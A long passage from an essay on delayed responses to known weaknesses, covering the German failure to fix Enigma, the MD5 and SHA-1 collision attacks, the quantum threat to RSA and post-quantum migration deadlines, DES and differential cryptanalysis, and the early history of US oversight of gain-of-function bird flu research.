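Anyone who knows the plugboard partner of the plaintext letter can calculate the partner of the cipher letter. Say the crib implies that A became B at the first position, B became C at the second, and C became A at the third. If a cable joins A to X, then *S*₁ turns X into B's partner, *S*₂ turns B's partner into C's partner, and *S*₃ must turn C's partner back into X. If it doesn't, the guess that A was joined to X was wrong. A has only 26 possible partners, counting itself when it has no cable, so the codebreaker needs at most 26 trials for each rotor setting instead of 150 trillion. With several such loops in a crib, almost every wrong rotor setting fails for all 26.

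The British Bombe, an electromechanical machine that Alan Turing designed and Gordon Welchman improved, ran these tests automatically. It had to test 60 × 17,576 = 1,054,560 rotor settings. The same bank of machines that would need 42 billion years for the full count would finish these in under two and a half hours. For this reason Ostwald (2023), in *Cryptographic design flaws of early Enigma*, calls the huge number of plugboard settings an "illusory complication", although he accepts that the plugboard strengthened the machine somewhat. For instance, an attacker without a crib could not use the method.

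A different plugboard would have been much harder to beat. In February 1928 the German defence ministry considered a version in which each cable carried current one way only, so that A could go to X without X going to A. It allowed about 10²⁶ arrangements, and the makers recorded that the ministry gave up "these astronomical numbers" for operational reasons. Welchman later wrote that one-way cables would have cut his section's output to "at best a delayed dribble". The main reason was that cables that swap two letters help the attacker, who can infer from a guess that A goes to X that X also goes to A. The larger number of arrangements mattered less.

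### Experts who broke their own machines

Germany had people able to find such faults. Erich Hüttenhain joined the cipher department of the armed forces high command in 1937 as its first mathematician. That year he and a colleague, Fritz Menzer, found that they could solve a message from the SZ40, a new machine for enciphering teleprinter traffic, within two days. In 1939 he examined another teleprinter machine, the Siemens T52, which the army considered secure, and found that he could solve it from a hundred letters without a crib. *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII* (Weierud and Zabell, 2019) describes several later breaks, including Heinrich Döring's of two versions of the T52 in 1942 and a third in 1943. After each one, the designers produced another version.

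In 1945 Fricke told TICOM, the British and American committee that questioned captured cryptographers, that the Germans had improved the T52 because they knew the early models could be broken. The improvements came late. Swedish codebreakers had been reading T52 messages on lines through Sweden for several years, starting in 1940. Even so, the Germans could sometimes act when their own experts found weaknesses. Enigma was harder to change because tens of thousands of soldiers and sailors already depended on it, and replacing a cipher in use is slow and expensive.

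German investigators found the first strong evidence against Enigma in Poland in 1939, when they discovered deciphered German messages among captured papers. The German army had just set up its first unit for protecting its own communications. Three of the unit's first members, Carl Boehm, Hans Pietsch and Friedrich Steinberg, had apparently never worked on ciphers before, and two came from insurance companies. They soon found the flaw that the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski had exploited. Operators enciphered the three-letter starting position of each message twice in a row, so the first and fourth letters of the message stood for the same letter, as did the second and fifth and the third and sixth. The army dropped the practice on 1 May 1940.

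But the investigators did not believe the Poles had used the flaw. In *Der Fall WICHER*, a study for the US National Security Agency, Meyer quotes their reasoning that the attack needed "a special deciphering machine" or a long run on punch-card equipment, and that it seemed doubtful Poland had made such an effort. The Poles had in fact built such a machine, a forerunner of the Bombe.

Bad luck and poor relations between offices also hindered the inquiry. The Polish officers the Germans questioned knew that the cipher had been solved but not how, and the young mathematicians who knew the method had escaped or went unrecognised. An army captain kept the captured papers from Wilhelm Fenner, a senior cryptographer in the armed forces high command, because their offices were on bad terms. In 1943 or 1944, two Polish prisoners in Hamburg volunteered that their bureau had read Enigma for years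 before the war, until a change made by the Germans stopped them. Pietsch went to see them but, according to a colleague, "did not bother to get details of the Polish method". The Germans concluded that the problem no longer existed.

### The spy's report of August 1943

The Germans also had evidence that the Allies were already reading their messages. On 10 August 1943, German military intelligence passed on a message from Switzerland that the Allies had been deciphering the orders to U-boats for several months and were reading all of them. The source was a Swiss-American in the US Navy Department. Meyer adds that the German navy had also become suspicious because Allied forces had turned up at all its meetings at sea between 3 and 11 August.

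According to *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States* (2014), which draws on captured files, the security staff answered that the enemy could not be reading the navy's messages continuously. They thought the enemy might have taken key lists from a sunk submarine, and ordered a change of settings using the codeword "Andromeda". Crews opened a sealed envelope containing a secret word and used the word's letters to shift every setting in the printed list by a fixed amount.

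The measure made sense against an enemy with a stolen list, who would have had a few hundred possibilities to test. British codebreakers described this as having "some nuisance value". It did almost nothing against an enemy who worked out each day's settings from the messages, because a shifted key was just another key to solve. The navy later accepted that the Allies had almost certainly read U-boat messages for a short time in 1943, but still assumed that this required captured or betrayed material.

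That assumption had some basis, since the Allies did capture key lists and sometimes relied on them. Because it was partly true, the security staff could explain nearly any suspicious loss by blaming a missing U-boat, a traitor or Allied radar. They would have had to attack the cipher themselves to show that the losses could have happened without any of these.

### Frowein's six months

In July 1944 the navy finally gave someone that task. Lieutenant Hans-Joachim Frowein had, by his own account, "no knowledge of the Enigma machine". He began with two officers and ten men, and later had only two men of any ability. By January 1945 he had a method that recovered the settings from 25 letters of guessed text. (Meyer gives 50 letters, but the other accounts, including those based on Frowein's interrogation, give 25.)

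Frowein also estimated the time and equipment the attack would need. For the three-rotor army machine, an enemy would punch a catalogue of 70,000 cards once and could reuse it as long as the rotor wiring stayed the same. Sorting the cards for one crib would take about 220 machine-hours. The US Army Security Agency calculated in *Notes on German High Level Cryptography and Cryptanalysis* (1946) that ten sorting machines could test a crib in a day. This was slower than a Bombe, but any large insurance company had the equipment.

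The navy gave Frowein a medal and changed little. He thought the main weakness was that the right-hand rotor moved its neighbour at only one position per turn, and the navy altered that. The Army Security Agency considered this response almost useless. It also found no sign that cryptographers in the army or the high command were worried when they saw Frowein's results.

A naval report dated 10 July 1944, the month Frowein started, comes closest to explaining why the Germans did not act on the theory. It called a solution conceivable if the enemy had gone to extraordinary mechanical lengths, and a suitable machine imaginable. The Germans had no such machine and were not planning one, because the question did not yet seem to justify the effort. Britain and the United States had judged the same effort worthwhile years earlier. The Germans had the right idea of the attack but badly underestimated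 how much effort an enemy would put into it.

### Organisation, assumptions and six agencies

Ratcliff blames organisation and basic assumptions more than technology. In this account, German intelligence officers started from the belief that nobody could read Enigma regularly, and each inquiry looked for some other leak and then cleared the machine. Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the navy's codebreaking service, still held this belief in 1970. He argued that the Allies would have boasted of such a success, and that his own service would have seen signs of it in the Allied messages it read. But the Allies had deliberately hidden such signs by sending the intelligence only in ciphers the Germans could not break, and by letting commanders act on it only when a second source could serve as cover.

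Weierud and Zabell give more weight to how German codebreaking was organised. Germany had six main codebreaking organisations, serving the high command, the army, the navy, the air force, the foreign office and the Nazi leadership, and most of them cooperated little. They began to hire mathematicians in numbers only from 1940, and engineers often designed a machine before any codebreaker examined it. The army would not let its own experts study its real messages, so they never saw how operators misused the system or how many cribs routine traffic supplied. Fricke recalled "a storm of protest" whenever they asked for a change. In 1942 the experts reported that all the army's hand ciphers could be solved, and the communications staff replied that Germany had won all its battles so far with those ciphers. The staff who made such decisions usually knew little about cryptography, an early example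 of experts being separated from decision-makers.

The doubled starting position is good evidence for the structural account. The army gave it up in May 1940, but the air force kept using it for one cipher until the Norwegian campaign ended in June, and the navy used it in several cases until mid-1944. A single security office with authority over all the services could have stopped it everywhere within weeks.

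Organizational structure explains less of the navy's failure in 1943 and 1944. Navy officers received the spy's report and ran their own machine, and Frowein worked for them. Ratcliff's explanation fits better here: the security staff had the facts but interpreted them on the assumption that keys had been stolen. By the time Frowein finished, the war had four months left, and even a willing navy could not have done much.

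Meyer argues that from 1943 the Germans acted as if they knew that the Allies had a large mechanised effort against Enigma, which challenges the idea that they were simply blind to the threat. In late 1942 the air force's chief signals officer reduced his estimate of Enigma's security from 100 to 80 percent and banned sending operational orders by radio. Army cryptographers wrote in a 1944 war diary that the navy's procedures were "totally inadequate from the point of view of security", and that extensive mechanical aids could solve even army messages if four shared the same settings. Couriers carried the orders for the Ardennes offensive that December. Meyer also notes that senior men told their interrogators that Enigma was unbreakable, while the wartime papers and the accounts of more junior staff show less confidence.

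The evidence refutes the strongest claims of German ignorance. The Army Security Agency, for example, wrote that not even a hint had reached Germany through agents or prisoners, but the same volume mentions an Allied prisoner in North Africa who described a large joint "park" of punch-card machines. Nobody followed up the lead. Still, the evidence doesn't show that the Germans knew the Allies were reading Enigma. Most of their precautions would also have made sense against traitors or captured keys, and Meyer himself concludes that they apparently never discovered the truth, since they didn't make the simple changes that would have shut the Allies out. They also moved their most secret traffic to teleprinter ciphers, which the Allies were reading too. It seems most likely that many Germans suspected a leak but few understood its source.

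### The improvements that came too late

Otto Buggisch, a schoolteacher with a doctorate in mathematics who tested ciphers for the army, listed Enigma's weaknesses for his captors in 1945. The right-hand rotor moved too regularly and the others too seldom, the machine used too few rotors at a time, operators had too few to choose from, and nobody could rewire the reflector. "Dr. Buggisch was so right!" the Army Security Agency commented, adding that fixing any one of these weaknesses could easily have kept the Allies from breaking Enigma.

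The navy's experience suggests that this was too generous. Its crews already chose from eight rotors, and on 1 February 1942 the U-boats switched to a machine that used four at a time instead of three. According to Crypto Museum, Bletchley Park could not read U-boat messages for the next nine months, until the British captured new key material. The codebreakers then began reading them again, helped from 1943 by faster American Bombes. One improvement could protect messages for months, but the Germans needed several at once or a steady series.

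They had more in preparation:

| Change | Ready or proposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reflector that operators could rewire | Invented in 1926 | The air force introduced it in 1944. The army found it too much trouble and used it on one key |
| Rotor with adjustable turning points | Ready for production in February 1943 | About 12,000 on order and nearly complete when the war ended |
| Cipher Device 39, a successor to Enigma | Designed in 1939 | Test models only |

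Wartime conditions explain part of the delay. By May 1944, bombing had destroyed the Frankfurt plant that was to build Cipher Device 39, and equipment for the front had priority for materials. The army had so many Enigmas in the field that it kept the same rotor wirings throughout the war, even though some machines were likely to be captured. Weierud and Zabell doubt that Germany could have changed machines on a large scale even if its leaders had wanted to. A partial change was also risky. The air force used the new reflector only for important messages and sent the rest with the old one on the same daily settings, so codebreakers who solved the ordinary messages only had to work out the new reflector's wiring to read the important ones.

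The delay over the adjustable rotor is harder to excuse. Meyer reports that the factory had its tools ready in February 1943, but officials put off a decision because they still considered Enigma secure. They approved the rotor only at conferences between November 1944 and January 1945, and the order was almost finished by May. The decision therefore took about 21 months or more, and production roughly half a year. In December 1943 army engineers had warned that fitting all three rotors would require redesigning the machine, though they could supply one for each machine within a reasonable time. The Army Security Agency thought the rotor would probably have stopped the Allies from reading Enigma.

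After the war, West Germany's foreign office adopted a much stronger machine developed from Cipher Device 39, and the government did not bring Enigma back.

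## MD5, SHA-1 and RSA: replacing cryptography known to be breakable

German cryptographers recorded Enigma's weaknesses in secret reports that few people read. Academic cryptographers now publish the attacks they find, so anyone who relies on a code can learn of its weaknesses, often years before criminals or spies can exploit them. Replacement has still been slow. Software companies kept using the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 long after researchers had found them weak, and many organisations have yet to replace the public-key encryption that Shor showed in 1994 a large enough quantum computer could break.

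### Fingerprints, signatures and keys

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string that serves as the file's fingerprint. MD5, which the cryptographer Ronald Rivest published in 1992, produces 128 bits. SHA-1, a US government standard from 1995, produces 160.

In public-key cryptography, each user has a public key and a matching private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. Computers mostly use this encryption at the start of a connection to agree on a shared secret key, a step called key establishment, and then switch to a faster cipher. To sign a document, a user applies their private key to the document's hash, and anyone can check the result with the public key.

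Because the signature covers only the hash, it is also valid for any other document with the same hash. Two such documents form a collision. Collisions must exist, since there are more possible files than hashes, so signatures are safe only if nobody can find one. The obvious method is to hash random files until two match. For a hash of *n* bits, this takes about 2^(*n*/2) attempts, according to Stevens's *A Survey of Chosen-Prefix Collision Attacks*. That is far fewer than 2^*n*, because each new hash can match any of the earlier ones. (For the same reason, a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday.) Finding a collision should therefore take about 2⁶⁴ attempts for MD5, which has 128-bit hashes, and 2⁸⁰ for SHA-1, which has 160-bit hashes. Cryptographers consider a hash function broken once somebody finds a faster way to produce collisions.

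To use a collision attack, an attacker has to create two documents together so that they have the same hash, and then persuade someone to sign the harmless one. The attack does not help anyone match the hash of an existing document.

### MD5, from the first warning to Flame

MD5 processes a file in blocks and mixes each block into a running result. If nobody can find collisions in the mixing step, the whole function is also safe from them. In 1993 the cryptographers Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers found collisions in the mixing step. This removed the main reason for trusting MD5, although it did not produce two files with the same hash. Stevens writes that the result should have been an important warning against the function's widespread adoption, which continued until 2004.

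A reader of the 1993 paper could not have worked out how soon a full attack would come or how much it would cost. But SHA-1 appeared two years later, when switching would have been far easier because much less software depended on MD5.

In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues presented two different files with the same MD5 hash. Their attack took about 2⁴⁰ computations. By 2009 other researchers had cut that to 2¹⁶, or 65,536, which a home computer can do in less than a second.

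The danger was still easy to dismiss, because Wang's two files differed only in stretches of random-looking data and it was hard to see how a criminal could use them. Over the next two years researchers produced colliding certificates with different public keys, and colliding documents that looked different on screen. In 2007 Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger showed how to make two files collide even if they began with completely different text.

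They and others turned this into a convincing threat in 2008. A browser checks that a website is genuine using its certificate, which links the site's name to its public key and is signed by a certificate authority, a company the browser trusts. The researchers bought an ordinary website certificate from a commercial authority that still signed with MD5. The signature on it was also valid for a second certificate they had prepared, which made them a certificate authority too, so they could have impersonated any secure website. The calculation took about a day on 215 PlayStation 3 consoles, and the attempt succeeded on the fourth weekend. To prevent misuse, the team backdated the forged certificate so that it had expired in 2004, and they warned the companies concerned before publishing.

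One certificate authority still using MD5 put every website at risk, including those that had moved to a better hash function, because a forger could issue false certificates for them too. Some authorities had kept using MD5 through four years of published collisions, but they quickly stopped after the warning. Microsoft barred MD5 from its programme for certificate authorities in 2009.

Microsoft had missed a use of MD5 in its own systems, an automated licensing service that still signed certificates with it. In 2012 security researchers discovered Flame, a program for spying on computers in the Middle East that was reportedly the work of the United States and Israel. Flame spread partly by posing as an official Windows update, using a certificate that led back to Microsoft. Its makers had obtained the certificate through the licensing service by means of an MD5 collision.

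When Stevens analysed the certificate, he found that the collision method differed from every published one, and concluded that world-class cryptanalysts had developed it. Flame may have been active since 2007. If so, spies may have been preparing or using their own version of the attack while others were still debating whether MD5 collisions mattered. Anyone who judged the danger from published attacks alone would have underestimated it.

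### SHA-1 had a better warning

Wang and colleagues also reported the first attack on the full SHA-1, in February 2005. It would have taken 2⁶⁹ computations instead of 2⁸⁰, still too many to carry out at a reasonable price. Bellovin and Rescorla write in *Deploying a New Hash Algorithm* that the team reported an improvement to 2⁶³ later that year. NIST deprecated SHA-1 for digital signatures in 2011, so government users could continue only at their own risk, and disallowed it for new signatures after 2013.

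In February 2017 Stevens and a team from Google and CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, published two PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. The search took about 2⁶³ computations, or roughly ten billion billion. The team spread the work over many machines and put the total at 6,500 years on a single processor plus 110 years on a single graphics chip. Wang's group had estimated nearly the same number of computations twelve years earlier. The computation needed for an MD5 collision, by contrast, had fallen by a factor of about 16 million in five years.

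Browser makers had prepared for this collision just in time. Google's Chrome had stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates from public authorities the month before. This time the companies had a good estimate of what a collision would cost, they remembered what had happened with MD5, and a replacement family of functions, SHA-2, had been a government standard since 2002.

SHA-1 lasted longer elsewhere. In 2020 researchers produced two keys for PGP, a program for private email, that belonged to different people but had the same SHA-1 hash, so anyone who vouched for one key also vouched for the other. The makers of the main free version then dropped SHA-1 from its current branch. NIST has told federal agencies to remove SHA-1 entirely by the end of 2030, 25 years after Wang's attack.

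### Why migration is slow when everyone agrees

Bellovin and Rescorla wrote soon after the 2005 attacks, when it was clear that MD5 and SHA-1 would both have to be replaced. They asked how users could change algorithms and still communicate with one another. At the start, every program supports only the old algorithm. Anyone who installs a program that supports only the new one can no longer communicate with most other people, so users will upgrade only to a program that supports both.

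An attacker can pretend to have old software, and an upgraded program that still supports the weak algorithm will accept it. Germany's air force created a similar weakness when it used its new Enigma reflector for only some messages. The only complete defence is to disable the old algorithm, which cuts off everyone who has not upgraded. Companies therefore delay doing so, and Bellovin and Rescorla remark that in practice old systems "never quite die off".

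Signed email was particularly hard to move to a new hash function, because a sender writing to someone for the first time could not tell which signatures the recipient's software could check. Senders could sign twice, with the old function and the new one, but when Bellovin and Rescorla informally asked programmers, they learned that few email programs handled double signatures reliably. An attacker could also delete the stronger signature.

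The designers of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, had made a different mistake by writing MD5 and SHA-1 into several of its steps, so nobody could replace either function without changing the protocol. In one step they had combined the two in case one failed, but both derive from an older function, MD4, and might share its weaknesses. The signature standard DSA worked only with SHA-1, so its users had to replace the signature and the hash together.

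On paper, most of these protocols let programs choose between algorithms, but nobody had thoroughly tested this because everyone had always chosen the same ones. Almost all the protocols Bellovin and Rescorla examined relied somewhere on both sides having the same hash functions.

Designers could have fixed much of this before any attack was practical by making algorithms replaceable and then practising the replacement. That would have shortened the preparation time without anyone having to predict when an attack would come. NIST now calls this ability crypto agility, and says in a white paper that the current migration has shown that adapting applications to new algorithms is still a significant challenge.

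### What Shor proved

RSA encryption relies on the fact that two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product. The product, *N*, is part of the public key, and anyone who can factor it can work out the private key. In the common version RSA-2048, *N* has 2,048 binary digits, or about 617 decimal digits.

Shor's algorithm finds a number's factors from a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, the starting number could be 7. Dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7 again, so the pattern repeats every four steps. The remainder halfway through the cycle is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. Not every starting number works, but at least half do.

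For a 617-digit number the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to follow. A quantum computer works with qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. It can calculate with a combination of all the powers at once, and a final measurement then gives information about the length of the pattern. Shor proved that the number of steps grows slowly enough to be manageable. In Gidney and Ekerå's design (*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, 2019), doubling the key length multiplies the main work by about eight, so users can't protect themselves just by choosing longer keys.

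Shor also solved a related problem, the discrete logarithm, on which elliptic-curve cryptography depends. Its private key is a number *k*, and its public key is the result of adding a fixed point on a curve to itself *k* times. Finding *k* from the public key is hard for ordinary computers but not for a quantum one. Elliptic curves became popular because their keys are short, typically 256 bits, but a smaller quantum computer can break shorter keys.

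People disagree about the quantum computer needed to run Shor's algorithm, but nobody seriously disputes the mathematics. In July 2026, *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) even set out the attacks on RSA-2048 and a standard elliptic curve as proofs that a computer can check.

### Estimates of the machine needed

The estimates below assume that qubits produce one error in every thousand operations, but the calculation needs billions of operations in a row. Engineers plan to solve this by combining hundreds or thousands of physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit, so most of the machine would be used to correct errors.

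| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fowler and colleagues, 2012 | RSA-2048 | 1 billion | about 1 day |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week |
| Google, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | under 500,000 | about 20 minutes |

The first row is the 2012 figure, which Gidney and Ekerå converted for comparison. They warned that their own numbers were rough, because doubling the error rate alone would raise the number of qubits by more than 10 percent.

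*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) cut the estimate from 20 million qubits to under a million while keeping the 2019 assumptions about the hardware. Gidney saved qubits by using approximate arithmetic, which needs less working space, and by packing idle qubits more tightly. His design holds 1,280 logical qubits in dense storage, at 430 physical qubits each, and another 131 in active use, at 1,352 each. With working space, the total is 897,864 physical qubits, which he rounded up to a million for safety. The computation would take about five days, longer than in the 2019 design.

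Babbush and Neven (2026) announced Google's figure for elliptic curves on 31 March 2026 in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), the paper itself, describes two designs that would take 18 and 23 minutes. A machine that did half the calculation in advance could find a private key in about nine minutes after the public key was revealed. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief could sometimes redirect money while the owner was spending it.

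Babbush and colleagues withheld their designs and released a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that a design of the stated size exists without seeing it. They argue that detailed attacks have become too dangerous to publish, but that people who overestimate the resources an attack needs will wait too long to defend themselves. Szilard had no such option in 1939, because publishing the number of neutrons per fission also gave Germany the information it needed.

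Other groups have produced estimates for different kinds of hardware. Xue and Covey (2026), in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, found that splitting the computer into connected modules would slow it by only about 10 percent if the connections were fast enough. The French company Alice & Bob estimates that 22,593 of its "cat qubits" could break RSA-2048 in about three days, as reported by Rehman (2026), in *Alice & Bob Estimates 22,593 Qubits to Break RSA-2048*. That number can't be compared with Google's, because cat qubits are supposed to suppress some errors by themselves. The estimate also comes from the company developing the hardware.

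### Standards, deadlines and use

NIST asked cryptographers for replacement algorithms in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. That November, Moody, Perlner and colleagues proposed in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2024) that US government agencies phase out the vulnerable algorithms after 2030 and stop using them altogether after 2035. NIST issued the final version on 27 October 2026, according to The Quantum Space's *PQC Migration* (2026).

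By then the president's June executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), had made the earlier date binding for the most important systems. It calls for new key establishment in them by the end of 2030 and new signatures by the end of 2031. Every agency had 30 days to name an official to lead the work. The order also asks for a rule requiring many government contractors to comply by the end of 2030. It makes specific bodies responsible for acting, but the whole programme depends on how much money Congress provides. According to *NIST IR 8547* (2024), an online guide to the timetable, a budget office memo gives the remaining federal systems until 2035.

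Some organisations are moving sooner. SecurityWeek reported that Google set itself a target of 2029 just before publishing its elliptic-curve estimate. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wants owners of classified and military networks to speed up, and the deadline for new purchases for those networks is 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026). According to a news summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *Quantum*, US agencies said in December 2026 that AI companies had told them of new cryptographic findings, which pose no immediate, widespread threat.

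Adoption of post-quantum cryptography is very uneven. In October 2025 the network company Cloudflare reported that more than half of the human web traffic reaching its servers used post-quantum key establishment. That happened fairly quickly because a handful of companies make the main browsers and run many of the servers. They could switch on the new method by default and keep the old one for everyone else, probably without most users noticing.

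Signatures are harder to replace. A signature under one of the new standards takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for a common version of RSA, according to slides by Regenscheid (2026) of NIST. The larger size could cause serious trouble where bandwidth is scarce, as in satellite navigation or messages between cars. Afifi-Sabet (2026) reports in *How seriously is your business taking the 'Q-Day' threat* that many businesses have hardly begun to switch, and that experts now talk more about limiting the damage.

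Some users can't migrate. About 1.7 million bitcoin are secured by an early type of script that makes the public key visible to everyone. Babbush and colleagues point out that many of the owners have lost their private keys or abandoned the coins, so nobody can move them. Whoever first builds a quantum computer that can derive the private keys could take these coins, unless the Bitcoin community agrees to destroy them first.

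### Mosca's inequality with current dates

Mosca's argument about when to start migrating comes down to a simple inequality. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the number of years until migration is complete, and *z* the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. Data is at risk if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

Preparation time is *y* and lead time is *z*. Mosca added *x* to allow for recorded messages. Intelligence agencies could already be collecting these messages, and the White House order cites that threat as a reason to act.

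Suppose a US agency handles messages that must stay secret for ten years. Counting from the end of 2026, *y* is 4 if the agency finishes by the end of 2030, and 9 if it takes until the end of 2035. *Operationalising Post Quantum TLS* put the arrival of the machine ten to thirty years away. The table gives the years to spare, *z* − *x* − *y*:

| Machine arrives in | Migration done by end of 2030 | Migration done by end of 2035 |
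|---|---|---|
| 10 years | −4 | −9 |
| 20 years | 6 | 1 |
| 30 years | 16 | 11 |

A result of −4 means that messages sent in the last four years before the switch become readable too soon. If the machine arrived in 2035 and migration took five years, the agency would have had to begin in 2020, four years before NIST had standards to offer. No timetable adopted today can protect messages that others have already recorded.

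For most signatures *x* is zero. A forger needs the machine at the moment of forging, and old recordings don't help if people have stopped accepting the old signatures by then, so migration only has to finish before the machine arrives. But *y* can be very long for equipment with a permanently built-in key, such as a satellite that nobody can visit.

### The case for waiting

Sceptics point out that quantum computers are still far from breaking public-key cryptography. Google's best processor, Willow, has 105 physical qubits, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, and Google estimates that breaking elliptic-curve cryptography would take nearly five thousand times as many. The mathematician Gil Kalai has long argued that noise will prevent large quantum computers from ever working.

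Public demonstrations of quantum factoring give little evidence of progress towards breaking RSA, because experimenters have mostly chosen very small numbers or numbers with special factors that make the job easy. In 2025 Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus mocked these records by matching them with a home computer from 1981, an abacus and a dog trained to bark three times.

The estimates may be too low. Real chips have defective qubits, but Gidney's design assumes that every qubit on the grid works, as Ivezic (2026) points out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*. Gidney does not expect a large enough machine by 2030 and sees no way to cut the number of qubits another tenfold without assuming better hardware.

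Moving early is also risky, because the new algorithms have had less testing than RSA. In July 2022 NIST kept the SIKE algorithm under consideration as a possible standard. Before the end of the month, two Belgian researchers had broken it in about an hour on a single processor core. A bank that had moved all its traffic to SIKE would have been less safe than one that had done nothing. Browsers deal with this risk by using an old and a new method together for key establishment, so an attacker has to break both.

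Encrypted traffic can be recorded now and decrypted later, which answers much of the sceptics' case. Somebody whose data must stay secret for 25 years has a problem even if a quantum computer able to break RSA doesn't arrive until 2045. Doing nothing is therefore justified only by a confident belief that such a machine is many decades away or impossible, not just unlikely by 2030. Gidney supports NIST's 2030 and 2035 dates for a related reason: "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow." The sceptics have a better case for signatures and for data that loses its value within weeks. Owners of these systems can reasonably put other work first if they are sure they can migrate quickly later.

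But they may not get a useful signal to start. One proposed trigger is a public demonstration of an attack on a small elliptic curve, with keys of perhaps 32 bits instead of 256. Babbush and colleagues think that would be too late, because a team that had solved the few problems of scale that limit progress could soon go from 32 bits to 256. They also expect the leading teams to become more secretive, and think the world could conceivably first learn of such a machine from thefts of cryptocurrency. The qubit estimates have so far given better warning than demonstrations, but they can only keep doing so if researchers continue to publish them.

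### DES, hardened before anyone used it

IBM once guarded against an attack while it was still designing the cipher, before there were any users to migrate. In the early 1970s its cryptographers designed what became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. By 1974 they had discovered that an attacker could learn about a cipher's key by encrypting pairs of slightly different messages and comparing the results. They chose the cipher's internal tables to resist this attack. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret, and outsiders suspected that the unexplained tables hid a back door.

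The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in 1990 under the name differential cryptanalysis, and found DES surprisingly resistant to it. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES at IBM, explained why it was resistant.

The designers could act on their discovery at once because they controlled the cipher and had no existing users to persuade to upgrade. But they kept the discovery secret, so only their own cipher benefited. In 1987 a Japanese team published the cipher FEAL without the same protection, and Biham and Shamir broke it easily.

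DES also had an obvious weakness in its key, which was only 56 bits long. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two of the inventors of public-key cryptography, estimated that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day, but the government kept the short key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. By then banks and government agencies had built DES into their systems, and NIST did not withdraw the standard until 2005.

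## Transmissible bird flu: an experiment on the list of concerns before it was done

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, had almost as much control over many bird flu experiments as IBM had over DES, because it chose which projects to fund. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that spread between mammals. Seven years earlier, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, had put this kind of experiment on a short list that deserved close scrutiny, but no rule required anyone to check either project against the list.

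H5N1 alarmed health officials in 1997, when it passed directly from poultry to people in Hong Kong. It still rarely spreads between people. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate that it killed about 60 percent of the people who caught it, compared with 1.1 percent for COVID-19 in the United States. The true figure for H5N1 may be lower, because doctors tend to miss mild cases. But a virus that spread as easily as ordinary flu could cause a catastrophic pandemic even if it were far less deadly.

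### A term with several meanings

Taken literally, "gain-of-function research" covers any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, including engineering bacteria to make insulin. The phrase became common in policy debates in 2011 because of the two bird flu projects. American policies have since used it more narrowly, for work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Officials have also written rules for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" and, since 2025, "dangerous gain-of-function research", each with its own definition. In *High Risk Research* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, even counts experiments that remove a trait as gain-of-function research if the change could make a microbe more harmful to people.

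The definition of gain-of-function research matters because funding depends on it. NIH paid for experiments on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and the results were published in 2016. Critics argue that a funding pause announced in 2014 should have covered this work. Defenders answer that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the changes had not made it more transmissible. NIH reportedly decided that the project fell outside the pause. Both sides could agree on what the scientists had done and still disagree about whether it met the definition.

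### The Fink report and the advisory board

In October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to public figures in the United States. The government responded by spending billions of dollars on defences against bioterrorism, much of it on pathogen research. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a reprint of a 2012 *Nature* article, Congress also asked the National Academies how to identify and regulate dual-use research, meaning well-intentioned research whose results could also do serious harm. Many biologists hoped to avoid heavier government rules by policing themselves, as they had after the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA.

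Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the committee. The Fink report, published in 2004, named seven classes of experiment that experts should review before anyone carries them out or publishes them in full. They are experiments that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or make a harmless microbe cause disease
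- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change the range of species that a pathogen infects
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

The committee wanted experts to review such work case by case, and it asked the government to set up a national board to advise on the subject. It did not propose a ban. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) started in June 2005 with 23 members, whose backgrounds ranged from biology and medicine to national security and law. NIH managed and supported it.

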